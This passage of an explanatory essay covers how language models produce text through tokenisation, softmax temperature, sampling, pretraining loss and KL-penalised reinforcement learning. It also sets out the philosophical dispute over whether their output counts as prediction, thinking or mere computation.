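# Sampling from a language model: prediction, thinking or mere computation

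## How a language model produces text, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such networks. To produce an answer, a fairly simple program picks one of the candidates according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

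People agree on that much, but they disagree about whether to call it prediction, thinking or mere mechanical computation. The choice matters because it affects whether words such as "believes" and "understands" literally apply to these systems. Most of the arguments are about one step of the process, so this section describes the steps first.

### From text to scores

The network works on numbers, so a program first cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols), each with its own ID number. Most developers choose the set of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate in *Large Language Models* with the string "abcababc". The most frequent neighbouring pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most frequent pair is now "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, but the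 alphabet is larger. On a huge collection of text, the same procedure expands a hundred or so characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The most common words become single tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which may reach the network as "str", "aw" and "berry". The network receives these pieces as three ID numbers with no letters in them, which largely explains why language models were notoriously bad at counting the r's in the word.

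A forward pass is one run of the network, from the token sequence to the probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024) describe its stages in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. The network first replaces each token's ID with a long list of numbers called an embedding. Roughly, tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, a mechanism called attention updates every token's list with information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), attention lets the network link "it" to "class" and not to "student". After the last block, a final layer produces one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more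 likely to come next, but logits are not yet probabilities, since they can be negative and need not add up to 1.

### From scores to a token

A formula called the softmax does the conversion. If $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. $T$ is the temperature, which the user or operator chooses and the network does not learn in training.

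Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and the text so far were "The sky is". Let the logits be 2 for "blue", 1 for "clear" and 0 for "grey". At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Other temperatures give other distributions from the same three logits (rounding makes two of the columns overshoot 1 slightly):

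| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| clear | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| grey | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Changing the temperature alters the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. At temperature 1, "blue" is about 2.7 times as probable as "clear"; at 0.5 it is 7.4 times as probable, and at 2 only 1.6 times. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the temperature and the difference between their logits, so adding 100 to every logit would leave the table unchanged. An operator can raise the probability of "blue" from 0.67 to 0.87 by lowering the temperature, without changing the network, which complicates interpreting such a number as the model's confidence.

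The network outputs this distribution, and separate, much simpler code then chooses a token from it. The code usually does this by sampling, which Keeling and Street liken to a weighted lottery. It generates a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 yields "blue", one from 0.67 to 0.91 yields "clear", and anything higher yields "grey". The same text with the same settings can therefore produce different continuations.

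The program can also restrict the lottery or do without it:

- Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, and sampling approaches the same result as the temperature falls towards zero.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.
- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, draws (with the same rescaling) from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach at least p.

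With k = 2, "grey" drops out and the other two probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. When the distribution changes shape, top-k sampling still keeps the same number of tokens, but top-p sampling may keep more or fewer. A p of 0.9 keeps two tokens at temperature 1 and all three at temperature 2, because "blue" and "clear" together reach only 0.81 at the higher temperature.

The case for truncation goes back to GPT-2, a model that OpenAI published in 2019. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced top-p sampling, describes two obvious ways of having GPT-2 continue the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for a continuation with high overall probability, got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish about Bolivian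 cattle. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the gibberish on the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together get too large a share of the probability. If the tail held just 2% of the probability at each step, a program drawing 200 tokens would have less than a 2% chance of never drawing from it ($0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$). Once a stray token is in the text, everything after it has to continue from there. Models have improved enormously since GPT-2 and no longer produce this kind of gibberish.

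### The loop

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, work through two steps of the cycle. The input is "So long and thanks for". The network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program draws "all", it appends it and runs the network on "So long and thanks for all", which gives "the" a probability of 0.77. If it then draws "the", it appends that too, and it continues until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text or reaches a length limit. In the basic loop, the program never revises a token. Each later forward pass treats the tokens already drawn as fixed input, like the words the user typed.

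The probability of a longer stretch is the product of the probabilities along the way. For "all the" it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where the bar means "given". These products shrink fast. Keeling and Street work out the case of 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each: the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.000014, or one in 70,000. So a tiny probability for a whole text is no sign that anything went wrong, since almost any particular text of some length has one.

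Another consequence is that greedy choice may miss the most probable text. For example, a first token A might have probability 0.6 and its rival B 0.4. If the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, greedy choice produces a text with probability at most 0.30 and misses one with probability 0.36. Checking every possible text would find the most probable one, but Baptista and colleagues note that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so this is infeasible in practice.

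A conversation with a chatbot uses the same loop with a longer input. The surrounding program puts the operator's instructions first (a "system prompt", such as an instruction to act as a helpful assistant), then the user's question, with markers that show who is speaking. The network continues the text from there. The dispute is about models that generate text from left to right, which are the dominant kind. Other kinds exist, such as diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once.

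### The two stages of training

Before a model can generate text this way, developers have to set its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. In pretraining, they run the network over a large body of existing text and adjust the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Meta's LLaMA-3 family of models was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner describe as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions or holding a conversation. Developers correct this in post-training, first by training the network further on example dialogues. They often then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole responses, a scoring procedure rates them for human preference or correctness, and the parameters shift towards responses that score well. Pretraining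 needs no generated text, as Baptista and colleagues point out, because the network only assigns probabilities to existing sequences, whereas reinforcement learning has to sample responses to score them.

### What is in dispute

Taken as plain claims, the three descriptions are as follows.

- Prediction: the output of a forward pass is an estimate of which token comes next.
- Computation: every step consists of arithmetic on numbers, plus a random draw.
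- Thinking: somewhere in the process, whether inside the network or over a run of sampled tokens, something happens that deserves to be called thinking or reasoning.

Put this way, the three views do not obviously conflict. Filling in the next token of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a prediction. It is also an exercise in logic, as Grzankowski and colleagues observe, and the machine does it by multiplying matrices. People usually accept a similar combination when explaining human behaviour, describing it in terms of both nerve cells and what the person wanted and believed.

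The dispute starts with the word "just". Someone who says a model is *just* predicting the next token, or *just* multiplying matrices, also claims that this description leaves no room for thought, or no need to mention it. That further claim requires its own argument. So does the claim that the process includes thinking, because anyone defending it has to say what thinking is and at which step it occurs.

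Grzankowski and colleagues call the two broad camps inflationism and deflationism. Inflationism is the view that at least some attributions of mental states or capacities to language models are accurate or appropriate, and deflationism is the view that none are. A single correct attribution would therefore make inflationism true, and an inflationist need not think that a chatbot has anything like a human mind. Few people defend either view for every mental state and capacity. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 for a deflationary view of one capacity, the understanding of meaning, and Anders Søgaard has defended an inflationary view of it. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever come closest to defending inflationism in general, but they stay neutral on consciousness.

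Such selective positions make sense because "having a mind" runs together several things.

- Thinking is a process, a passage from one state to another, as when someone works from premises to a conclusion.
- Belief is a standing condition of taking something to be true. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France.
- Understanding, in this debate, mostly means grasping what words mean and what in the world they refer to.
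- Conscious experience is the felt side of life: what pain, joy or confusion is like for whoever has it.

Belief and feeling can occur separately. A newborn baby presumably feels pain but has no beliefs about geography, and a machine might have beliefs but feel nothing. On one well-known account, which Grzankowski and colleagues take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a belief is an inner state that has a certain content and plays the right causal role in what the system does, whether or not the system feels anything. Theories of consciousness tend to require more. Some hold that experience depends on a living, metabolising body. Others require feedback loops of a kind that the transformer, the standard design for these networks, lacks, according to a view that Millière and Buckner report as widely shared. Someone who accepts both Fodor's account of belief and one of these theories can consistently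 grant that a language model believes things and deny that it feels anything.

The separation isn't always clean, though. Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, holds that a person draws an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. Demanding accounts like this one tie reasoning to beliefs and other attitudes, so anyone who accepts such an account and denies that a language model has beliefs must also deny that it reasons. More permissive accounts require only transitions between inner states that follow a general procedure whatever the subject matter, so on these accounts a system might reason without having beliefs in the full human sense. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about logits, draws and loops and still disagree about whether the machine thinks, because they have different ideas of what thinking requires.

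## In what sense the output is a prediction

Much of the talk of prediction goes back to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* in 1951. A player sees the beginning of an English passage and guesses the next letter (a space counts as a letter). The experimenter corrects any wrong guess, and the player moves on to the next letter. In one passage, a player guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

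In another version the player kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses it took. Of 102 letters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and only 8 took more than five. The list of these counts contains as much information as the passage. An identical twin of the player, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover the text from the list by taking his first guess wherever it has a 1, his second wherever it has a 2, and so on. A list that is mostly 1s compresses well, so a passage that is easy to guess contains little information per letter. From counts like these, Shannon estimated that a letter of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for a reader who has seen the 100 letters before it. (One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.) If all 27 symbols were equally likely, a letter would carry nearly 4.8 bits.

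The player was guessing letters that were already printed. Shannon also ran the game backwards, so that the player had to guess the letter *before* the ones already known. The player found this much harder but scored only slightly worse, with 66 right first guesses out of 101, against 70 in the usual direction. So a prediction in this sense need not be about the future, but the letter must be fixed before the player guesses, because otherwise the guess couldn't be wrong.

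### How pretraining scores a prediction

Pretraining is much the same game, played with the tokens of existing text. Shannon's player only had to rank the letters, whereas the network has to give every token a probability. The penalty, which engineers call the log loss, is

$$-\log p(\text{actual next token})$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. If the token that came next had a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit; at 1/4 it is 2 bits, and at 1/100 about 6.6. As the probability approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. (Developers usually use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

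Suppose a question about the capital of Australia appears repeatedly in the training text, followed by "Sydney" 60% of the time, "Canberra" 30% and "I don't know" 10%. These percentages are invented, and for simplicity each answer counts as one token. This table gives the average loss for four ways of spreading the probability. The last column uses a different scoring rule, in which the network's score is the probability it gave to the answer that appears in the text.

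| Sydney / Canberra / don't know | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average credit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 1.30 bits | 0.46 |
| equal thirds | 1.58 bits | 0.33 |
| 0.9 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 1.75 bits | 0.57 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | infinite | 0.60 |

The rival scheme rewards exaggeration, because a network gets the best score by putting all its probability on "Sydney". Log loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real shares. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

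The proof is short. Write $q_i$ for the true share of answer $i$ and $p_i$ for the network's probability. The average loss is $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$. It exceeds the average loss of a network that gives exactly the true shares by

$$\sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It can't be negative. With natural logarithms, $\log x$ is at most $x - 1$, so $\sum_i q_i \log (p_i/q_i)$ is at most $\sum_i q_i (p_i/q_i - 1)$, which is $\sum_i p_i - \sum_i q_i = 1 - 1 = 0$. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, so it is at least 0. It is zero only if every $p_i$ equals $q_i$, so the true shares are the unique best answer.

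Even a perfect predictor has some loss, 1.30 bits in the example. This loss is the entropy of the next token. Shannon estimated the same kind of quantity for letters, so people can score machines on his scale. Matt Mahoney reports in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* that a statistical model had reached 1.22 bits per character by 1996, within the range Shannon derived from human guesses.

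In pretraining, "prediction" is the right word for the network's output. The text already has a next token, which the output doesn't affect, and the loss measures how much probability the network assigned to that token. But the network is estimating how text continues, which may differ from what is true. In the example, an ideal predictor gives the wrong city a probability of 0.6, which is correct as a prediction about the text.

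Most long contexts occur only once in the training text, so the network has to estimate how often each token would follow them from similar contexts. Pretraining normally scores the distribution at temperature 1. If an operator lowers the temperature to 0.5, the same logits give "Sydney" a probability of 0.78, and the average loss rises from 1.30 to 1.47 bits. The sharper distribution therefore predicts the text less well, though it may be more useful.

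### When there is no next token yet

When a user types the question about Australia into a program that runs this network, the forward pass is the same as before and still gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6. But this time no existing text supplies the next token, so "Sydney" becomes the next token only if the program draws it.

A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain can be wrong. If a machine made it rain on 60% of days, chosen at random, the frequency of rain would match its setting whatever the weather would otherwise have done, so checking that frequency would only test the machine. Similarly, running the question a thousand times and getting "Sydney" about 600 times would only show that the random number generator works.

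For a base model, the 0.6 is still a prediction in the sense that it estimates how a text like the training text would continue if it began this way. Anyone can test such estimates on existing text that was not used in training. Similarly, when operators give a weather model invented conditions, the output doesn't describe an actual day, but it still depends on what the model has learned about real ones. Sampling then produces one example of the continuations that the estimate describes. If the program draws "Sydney", the next forward pass estimates how a text continues once somebody has written that word.

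This explains why a base model can predict text fairly well and still be useless for answering questions. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a writer for the online magazine The Argument describes typing "who was the president in 1880" into a small base model running on a laptop. The model continued with invented details in the style of a political history textbook. A fragment like that is probably followed by more prose about the president more often than by a bare name, so the model got the kind of text roughly right even though it made up the facts.

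The Argument also says that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors, because developers train them further, starting with training to follow instructions. This is right about the finished products, but the first stage of that training still teaches the network to predict the next token. Developers train it on example dialogues, generally with the same log loss, and compare its output with the actual next token. If the people who wrote the dialogues answered "Canberra" 95% of the time, the best-scoring probability is 0.95. The output is still a forecast, though of a different, more carefully chosen body of text, and the target changes only with reinforcement learning.

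### What reinforcement learning does to the probabilities

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own whole responses, so no reference text supplies the right next token. The score often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code runs. In a review of 2025 that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described training on such verifiable rewards as the major new stage that developers added that year.

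If training maximised the expected reward and nothing else, the best possible model would give all its probability to the highest-scoring response, or share it among several if they tied. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point to work on translation, summarisation and story generation in which models lost fluency and variety as a result. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $q_i$ is now the original model's probability for response $i$, $p_i$ the new probability and $r_i$ the reward, training tries to maximise

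$$\sum_i p_i r_i \;-\; \beta \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The second sum is again a KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the original. To find the maximum, define

$$p^*_i = \frac{q_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j q_j\, e^{r_j/\beta}$$

where $Z$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r_i = \beta \log (p^*_i/q_i) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r_i$ turns the whole objective into

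$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p^*_i}$$

The first term is a constant. The sum in the second is a divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$. The best model therefore gives each response its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on AI agents, includes the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps.

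The base model's probabilities for the Australian question are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with "Canberra" at 0.3. If the reward is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for anything else, then at $\beta$ = 0.5 the probability of "Canberra" is multiplied by $e^2$, or 7.39, and the others by 1. The products are 0.6, 2.22 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 2.92, gives 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03. The last column of this table shows each distribution's score on the original text, in which the shares are still 60%, 30% and 10%.

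| | Sydney | Canberra | Don't know | Log loss on the original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 bits |
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 1.46 bits |
| β = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 1.97 bits |
| β = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 4.63 bits |

As the model's answers improve, its predictions of text get worse. The model with $\beta$ = 0.2 is a much worse predictor, by the standard used in pretraining, than one that assigns each answer a probability of one third. The 0.98 it assigns to "Canberra" is not an estimate of how often texts continue with that word.

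Some of the old estimates remain, however, because the penalised optimum changes the relative probability of two responses only if their rewards differ. "Sydney" and "I don't know" earn the same reward, so "Sydney" is still six times as probable in every row. If the model could phrase the right answer in two ways that scored equally well, their ratio would also stay as it was after pretraining.

In longer responses, the change also affects tokens that are neither right nor wrong in themselves. Suppose the base model starts a response with "The" 90% of the time and with "First" 10% of the time. Responses starting with "The" end in the right answer 30% of the time, and those starting with "First" do so 80% of the time, perhaps because they work through the problem. At $\beta$ = 0.5 the average factor is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7, or 2.92, for "The" and 6.11 for "First", so the probability of "First"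 rises from 0.10 to about 0.19. "First" becomes more probable because responses that start with it are more likely to end in the right answer, even though the training text hasn't changed and the word itself earns no reward.

### A grandmaster's move and a winning move

Garrin McGoldrick uses chess to draw the contrast, in an article that the blogger Stephen Downes (2026) quotes and finds convincing. One program outputs the move that a grandmaster would most likely play in a given position. Another outputs the move most likely to win, and it has learned partly from games it generated by its own exploration. Both produce a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it "would be strange" to call the second a next-move predictor.

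The two programs differ in what counts as a mistake. Suppose that in some position nearly every grandmaster would play a natural-looking move that loses to a hidden trap. That move is the correct output for the first program but a mistake for the second.

The second program also makes predictions, because it has to estimate the chance of winning, and the result of the game can support those estimates or not. But that doesn't make its output a prediction. A doctor who prescribes the drug most likely to work is predicting what the drug will do, yet nobody would call the prescription itself a prediction of what she will prescribe. A tuned language model still produces one token at a time, but a person at a keyboard also produces text in order. Producing text this way leaves open whether the text is a forecast of anything.

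Real language models fall on both sides of McGoldrick's line. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, tried one that plays by continuing the written record of a game, and it made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. Carlini stresses that it "is not playing to win". It continues the record in a likely way, and he guesses that this produces good moves because most games people post online are good.

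In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games from the website Lichess, with four tokens to a move. They then trained the same models to write out some possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. In this last stage, a model received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise, regardless of what a human would have played.

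On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, though it also reinforced some wrong ones. The models solved more puzzles at the first attempt, but for the larger models the share solved at least once in 16 attempts barely changed, and in some cases it fell slightly. A model's pretraining loss was also a good indicator of how well it would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, so the quality of the original predictor still mattered a great deal.

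The reweighting formula allows for both effects on correct moves. For a move with an old probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, the new probability is only 0.007 at $\beta$ = 0.5, but 0.96 at $\beta$ = 0.1. Wrong moves have a reward of 0, so under the formula their probability can only fall, or stay the same if the model never finds the solution. Some wrong moves did become more likely, so actual training evidently doesn't reach the theoretical optimum.

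People disagree about how much each kind of training contributes to today's models. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that imitation contributes more. According to one comment there, imitation gets information from every token, while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to learn something new. On this view, reinforcement learning may mainly give a model a better sense of when to use the methods it already learned from text. That seems plausible, though it fits the results on easy puzzles better than those on hard ones. Even if it is right, the source of a model's abilities doesn't settle whether its output is a prediction, since a chess player who learned everything from grandmasters' games can still choose moves in order to win.

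The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) that further training can change what a language model is for. They compare it to Play-Doh, which started out as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers began improving it as a toy. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, by contrast, but its makers designed and refined it to displace water. A language model is more like Play-Doh, because developers optimise it to answer questions and don't merely find that it can. The argument is about function, so it would hold even if the further training had made only a small adjustment.

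### Predicting what a good answer would be

The tuned model's output can arguably still be called a prediction, because the formula for the tuned model has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Korbak and colleagues treat the original model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the strength of the evidence and the tuned model as the result of the update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also describes the tuned model as the pretrained one updated on the reward. So perhaps tuning only changes what the output estimates, from how a text would continue to how it would continue *given that the answer is a good one*.

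The tuned probabilities are frequencies of answers in a filtered collection, and someone could check them by building that collection. If the base model answers the Australian question 1,000 times, and a judge accepts every right answer but only 13.5% of the others (13.5% is $e^{-2}$, the ratio of the two factors at $\beta$ = 0.5), the judge keeps all 300 answers of "Canberra", about 81 of the 600 for "Sydney" and about 14 of the 100 for "I don't know". The share of "Canberra" in the remaining 395 answers is 0.76, the same as in the tuned model.

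The comparison also helps to explain why the penalty works. Korbak and colleagues note that models degenerate when they are trained to maximise reward without it, while some methods that bring a model close to a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning. They conclude that penalised training succeeds because it keeps the model close to a distribution, and that "reinforcement learning" is a poor name for it. If they are right, a tuned model is more like a predictor than McGoldrick's chess program is, because the program does not need to preserve the variety of human play.

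A prediction in the ordinary sense can be conditional. "If it rains, they'll cancel the match" is a prediction, and it can be false. The evidence is harder to square with the ordinary sense. In an ordinary update somebody has found something out, but here nobody has observed that the answer is good. Korbak and colleagues say that the evidence comes from the *assumption* that the model is optimal by the standard of the reward. The developer picks both the reward and $\beta$, which fixes how lenient the imaginary judge is. Changing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.76 to 0.98 without any new information about Australia or about what people write. People would stop calling a weather forecaster's probabilities forecasts if they changed like that whenever her employer turned a dial.

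The Bayesian description also fits too many cases. If the developer rewards "Sydney" instead, the same formula gives "Sydney" 0.92, and one could say that the model predicts what an answer would be, given that it is the kind the developer wants. In fact, the description fits any new distribution that gives no probability to responses the old one ruled out, because setting $r_i = \beta \log (p_i/q_i)$ yields a reward that makes the new distribution the correct update. Korbak and colleagues similarly object that calling the procedure reinforcement learning is a redescription that happens to be correct for one choice of reward. Their objection applies equally to calling its result a prediction.

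Actual training only approximates the update. The network may have no parameter setting that produces the ideal distribution. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some experimental regularities, such as how reward grows as a model moves away from its starting point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training early.

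The reply therefore preserves a technical sense of "predict", in which the tuned model's output matches the frequencies in a collection of answers defined by the developer's reward, though usually nobody has assembled that collection. In the ordinary sense, a prediction is judged against something that the predictor and its makers don't determine. Pretraining meets that condition, and so does a base model's estimate of how existing text continues. The 0.76 for "Canberra" doesn't, and it is more natural to describe it as the tuned model's probability of giving that answer.

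## Whether being mere computation rules out thinking

Many people who deny that language models think don't care much whether the output counts as a prediction. They point to the machinery, and their argument usually has two steps:

1. A language model only multiplies matrices. (In another version, it only predicts tokens.)
2. Therefore it doesn't think.

The first step is nearly true of a forward pass, though networks also apply other simple functions between the multiplications. But the conclusion needs the unstated premise that if a lower-level description covers every step a system takes, no mental description of that system is true.

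Hardly anyone accepts, for other kinds of description, that a true account of a thing's workings rules out a description of what it does. A pocket calculator moves electric charge around, and it also adds. A complete account of the charges wouldn't make it false that the calculator added 17 and 25. Saying that it "only" moves charge, like saying "just", makes it easy to miss the premise that the first description excludes the second.

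The argument is older than computers. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained perception. As *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same argument applies to a brain, since a visitor walking among giant neurons would see them squirting chemicals. Leibniz could accept this because he thought that perception belonged only to simple substances, which have no parts. Most people who call language models mere calculation believe that brains think, so they have to explain why the lower-level description rules out thought in a computer but not in a brain.

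### Where the reduction stops

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber ask why anyone who reduces a model to what it "really" does should stop at tokens. A stricter critic could say that the model only crunches numbers. Few people want to say this, and they think that's because developers trained the network to predict tokens, which made prediction the function of the number crunching. But by their Play-Doh argument, later training can change that function. If training is what justifies describing the number crunching as predicting tokens, further training should justify describing the token prediction as giving answers.

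This argument counts against the view that token prediction is the only correct level of description. A critic could still choose the lowest level and say the model only does arithmetic, but by that standard "next-token predictor" is as much an embellishment as "question answerer", and a brain only does chemistry.

Their second argument is that reducing models to token prediction fails to explain why they are good at different things. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. The first is good at naming the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain the difference. An obvious explanation is that they learned from different text, but that relies on what each model has learned, not just on the fact that it predicts tokens.

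Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the reduction to the gene's-eye view in biology, which George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularised. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes. One difficulty is that some stretches of DNA spread by copying themselves within the genome, even when this disrupts how the genome functions. Selection favours the copying at the level of the gene and opposes it at the level of the genome, so a biologist who tracks only genes misses half of the conflict. Supporters of the gene's-eye view, however, often cite this kind of DNA as evidence for it. The philosopher David Hull proposed keeping both levels. He distinguished replicators, the units that get copied, from interactors, the units that interact with their environment and whose success determines which replicators spread. Similarly, a language model assembles text from tokens, but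 a user needs a whole answer.

The comparison has some mathematical basis. Simple reinforcement learning makes a successful response more probable in the same way that natural selection gives a successful type a larger share of a population. The reweighting formula for penalised training has exactly this form. If 30% of a population each had 7.39 times as many offspring as the rest, their descendants would make up 76% of the next generation, just as the probability of "Canberra" rose from 0.30 to 0.76.

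So a good explanation of a language model needs more than the token level. The higher levels need not be mental, since a genome is also organised above the level of its genes and doesn't think. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber propose only that a model also maps a network of associations among tokens, and they leave open whether it is sensitive to meaning. They also distinguish "next-token predictor" from "stochastic parrot", Emily Bender and her colleagues' 2021 name for a system that produces strings without knowing what they mean. A next-token predictor could in principle use meanings, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything.

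*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly concludes that "next-token predictor" describes the mechanism accurately but is misleading as a complete account. For example, when a program lets a model use tools and feeds the results back into its input, the same predictions determine the model's actions.

### Arguments from a model's history

More careful critics grant that a fluent answer would normally be evidence of a mind, but argue that the way the model produced it cancels that evidence. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call these arguments etiological, meaning they are about causes. Some critics argue that nothing mental is needed to explain the behaviour (superfluity arguments). Others argue that nothing mental could explain it, because the system lacks something the mental state requires (exclusion arguments). Either kind of argument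 can be based on how developers trained the model or on how it works now. The examples in this table follow theirs.

| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | The training text is full of people describing their feelings, which is enough to explain why a model produces such descriptions. | Understanding comes from communicating with other speakers, and the model learned by predicting text. |
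| **Mechanism** | Next-token prediction fully explains what looks like an assertion, so there is no need to suppose a belief behind it. | Only a creature with a body can feel pain, and matrix multiplication is a disembodied process. |

A superfluity argument succeeds only if the mental and non-mental explanations can't both be accepted and the non-mental one is better.

The first condition is hard to meet, because most people accept both nerve cells and beliefs as explanations of human behaviour. Anyone who says that matrix multiplication rules out belief must either say that nerve cells rule out human belief or explain why the two cases differ. A few philosophers would say that nerve cells do rule it out, because if physical causes are enough to produce every movement, mental causes add nothing. But Jerry Fodor wrote that if his wanting something wasn't literally responsible for his reaching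 for it, then practically everything he believed was false and "it's the end of the world".

Explaining a model's output by its training often doesn't rule out reasoning either. A common argument is that a model doesn't reason because it merely learned to predict tokens from text that contains many worked problems. But completing the syllogism about Socrates is both a prediction and an exercise in logic, and training on such examples may be how a model learns to reason. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point that next-token prediction describes the task a model solves and leaves open which algorithm it uses.

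For the second condition, critics usually argue from parsimony that an explanation without mental states is better because it assumes less. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that parsimony only decides between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and that these aren't. In the Sally-Anne test, a standard test of whether children can keep track of what others believe, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model answers "in the basket" because it can keep track of false beliefs, it should also manage stories with other people and other objects. That hypothesis could turn out to be wrong, whereas "it predicts the next token" fits every possible answer, including "in the box".

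Critics sometimes respond that their view predicts that a model will fail when the story changes slightly. But that prediction comes from the hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns. Next-token prediction is compatible with both superficial matching and a general ability to track beliefs, so it doesn't favour either.

This reply works against the slogan, but less clearly against the computation itself. Someone with the network's parameters could calculate its exact probabilities for any Sally-Anne story, which no hypothesis about beliefs could do. But the calculation wouldn't show what the stories the model gets right have in common, or what a different model would do. Explaining those things requires a more general hypothesis, and "it matches superficial patterns" is as general as "it tracks beliefs". So the complaint that the slogan is uninformative doesn't by itself favour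 a mental explanation.

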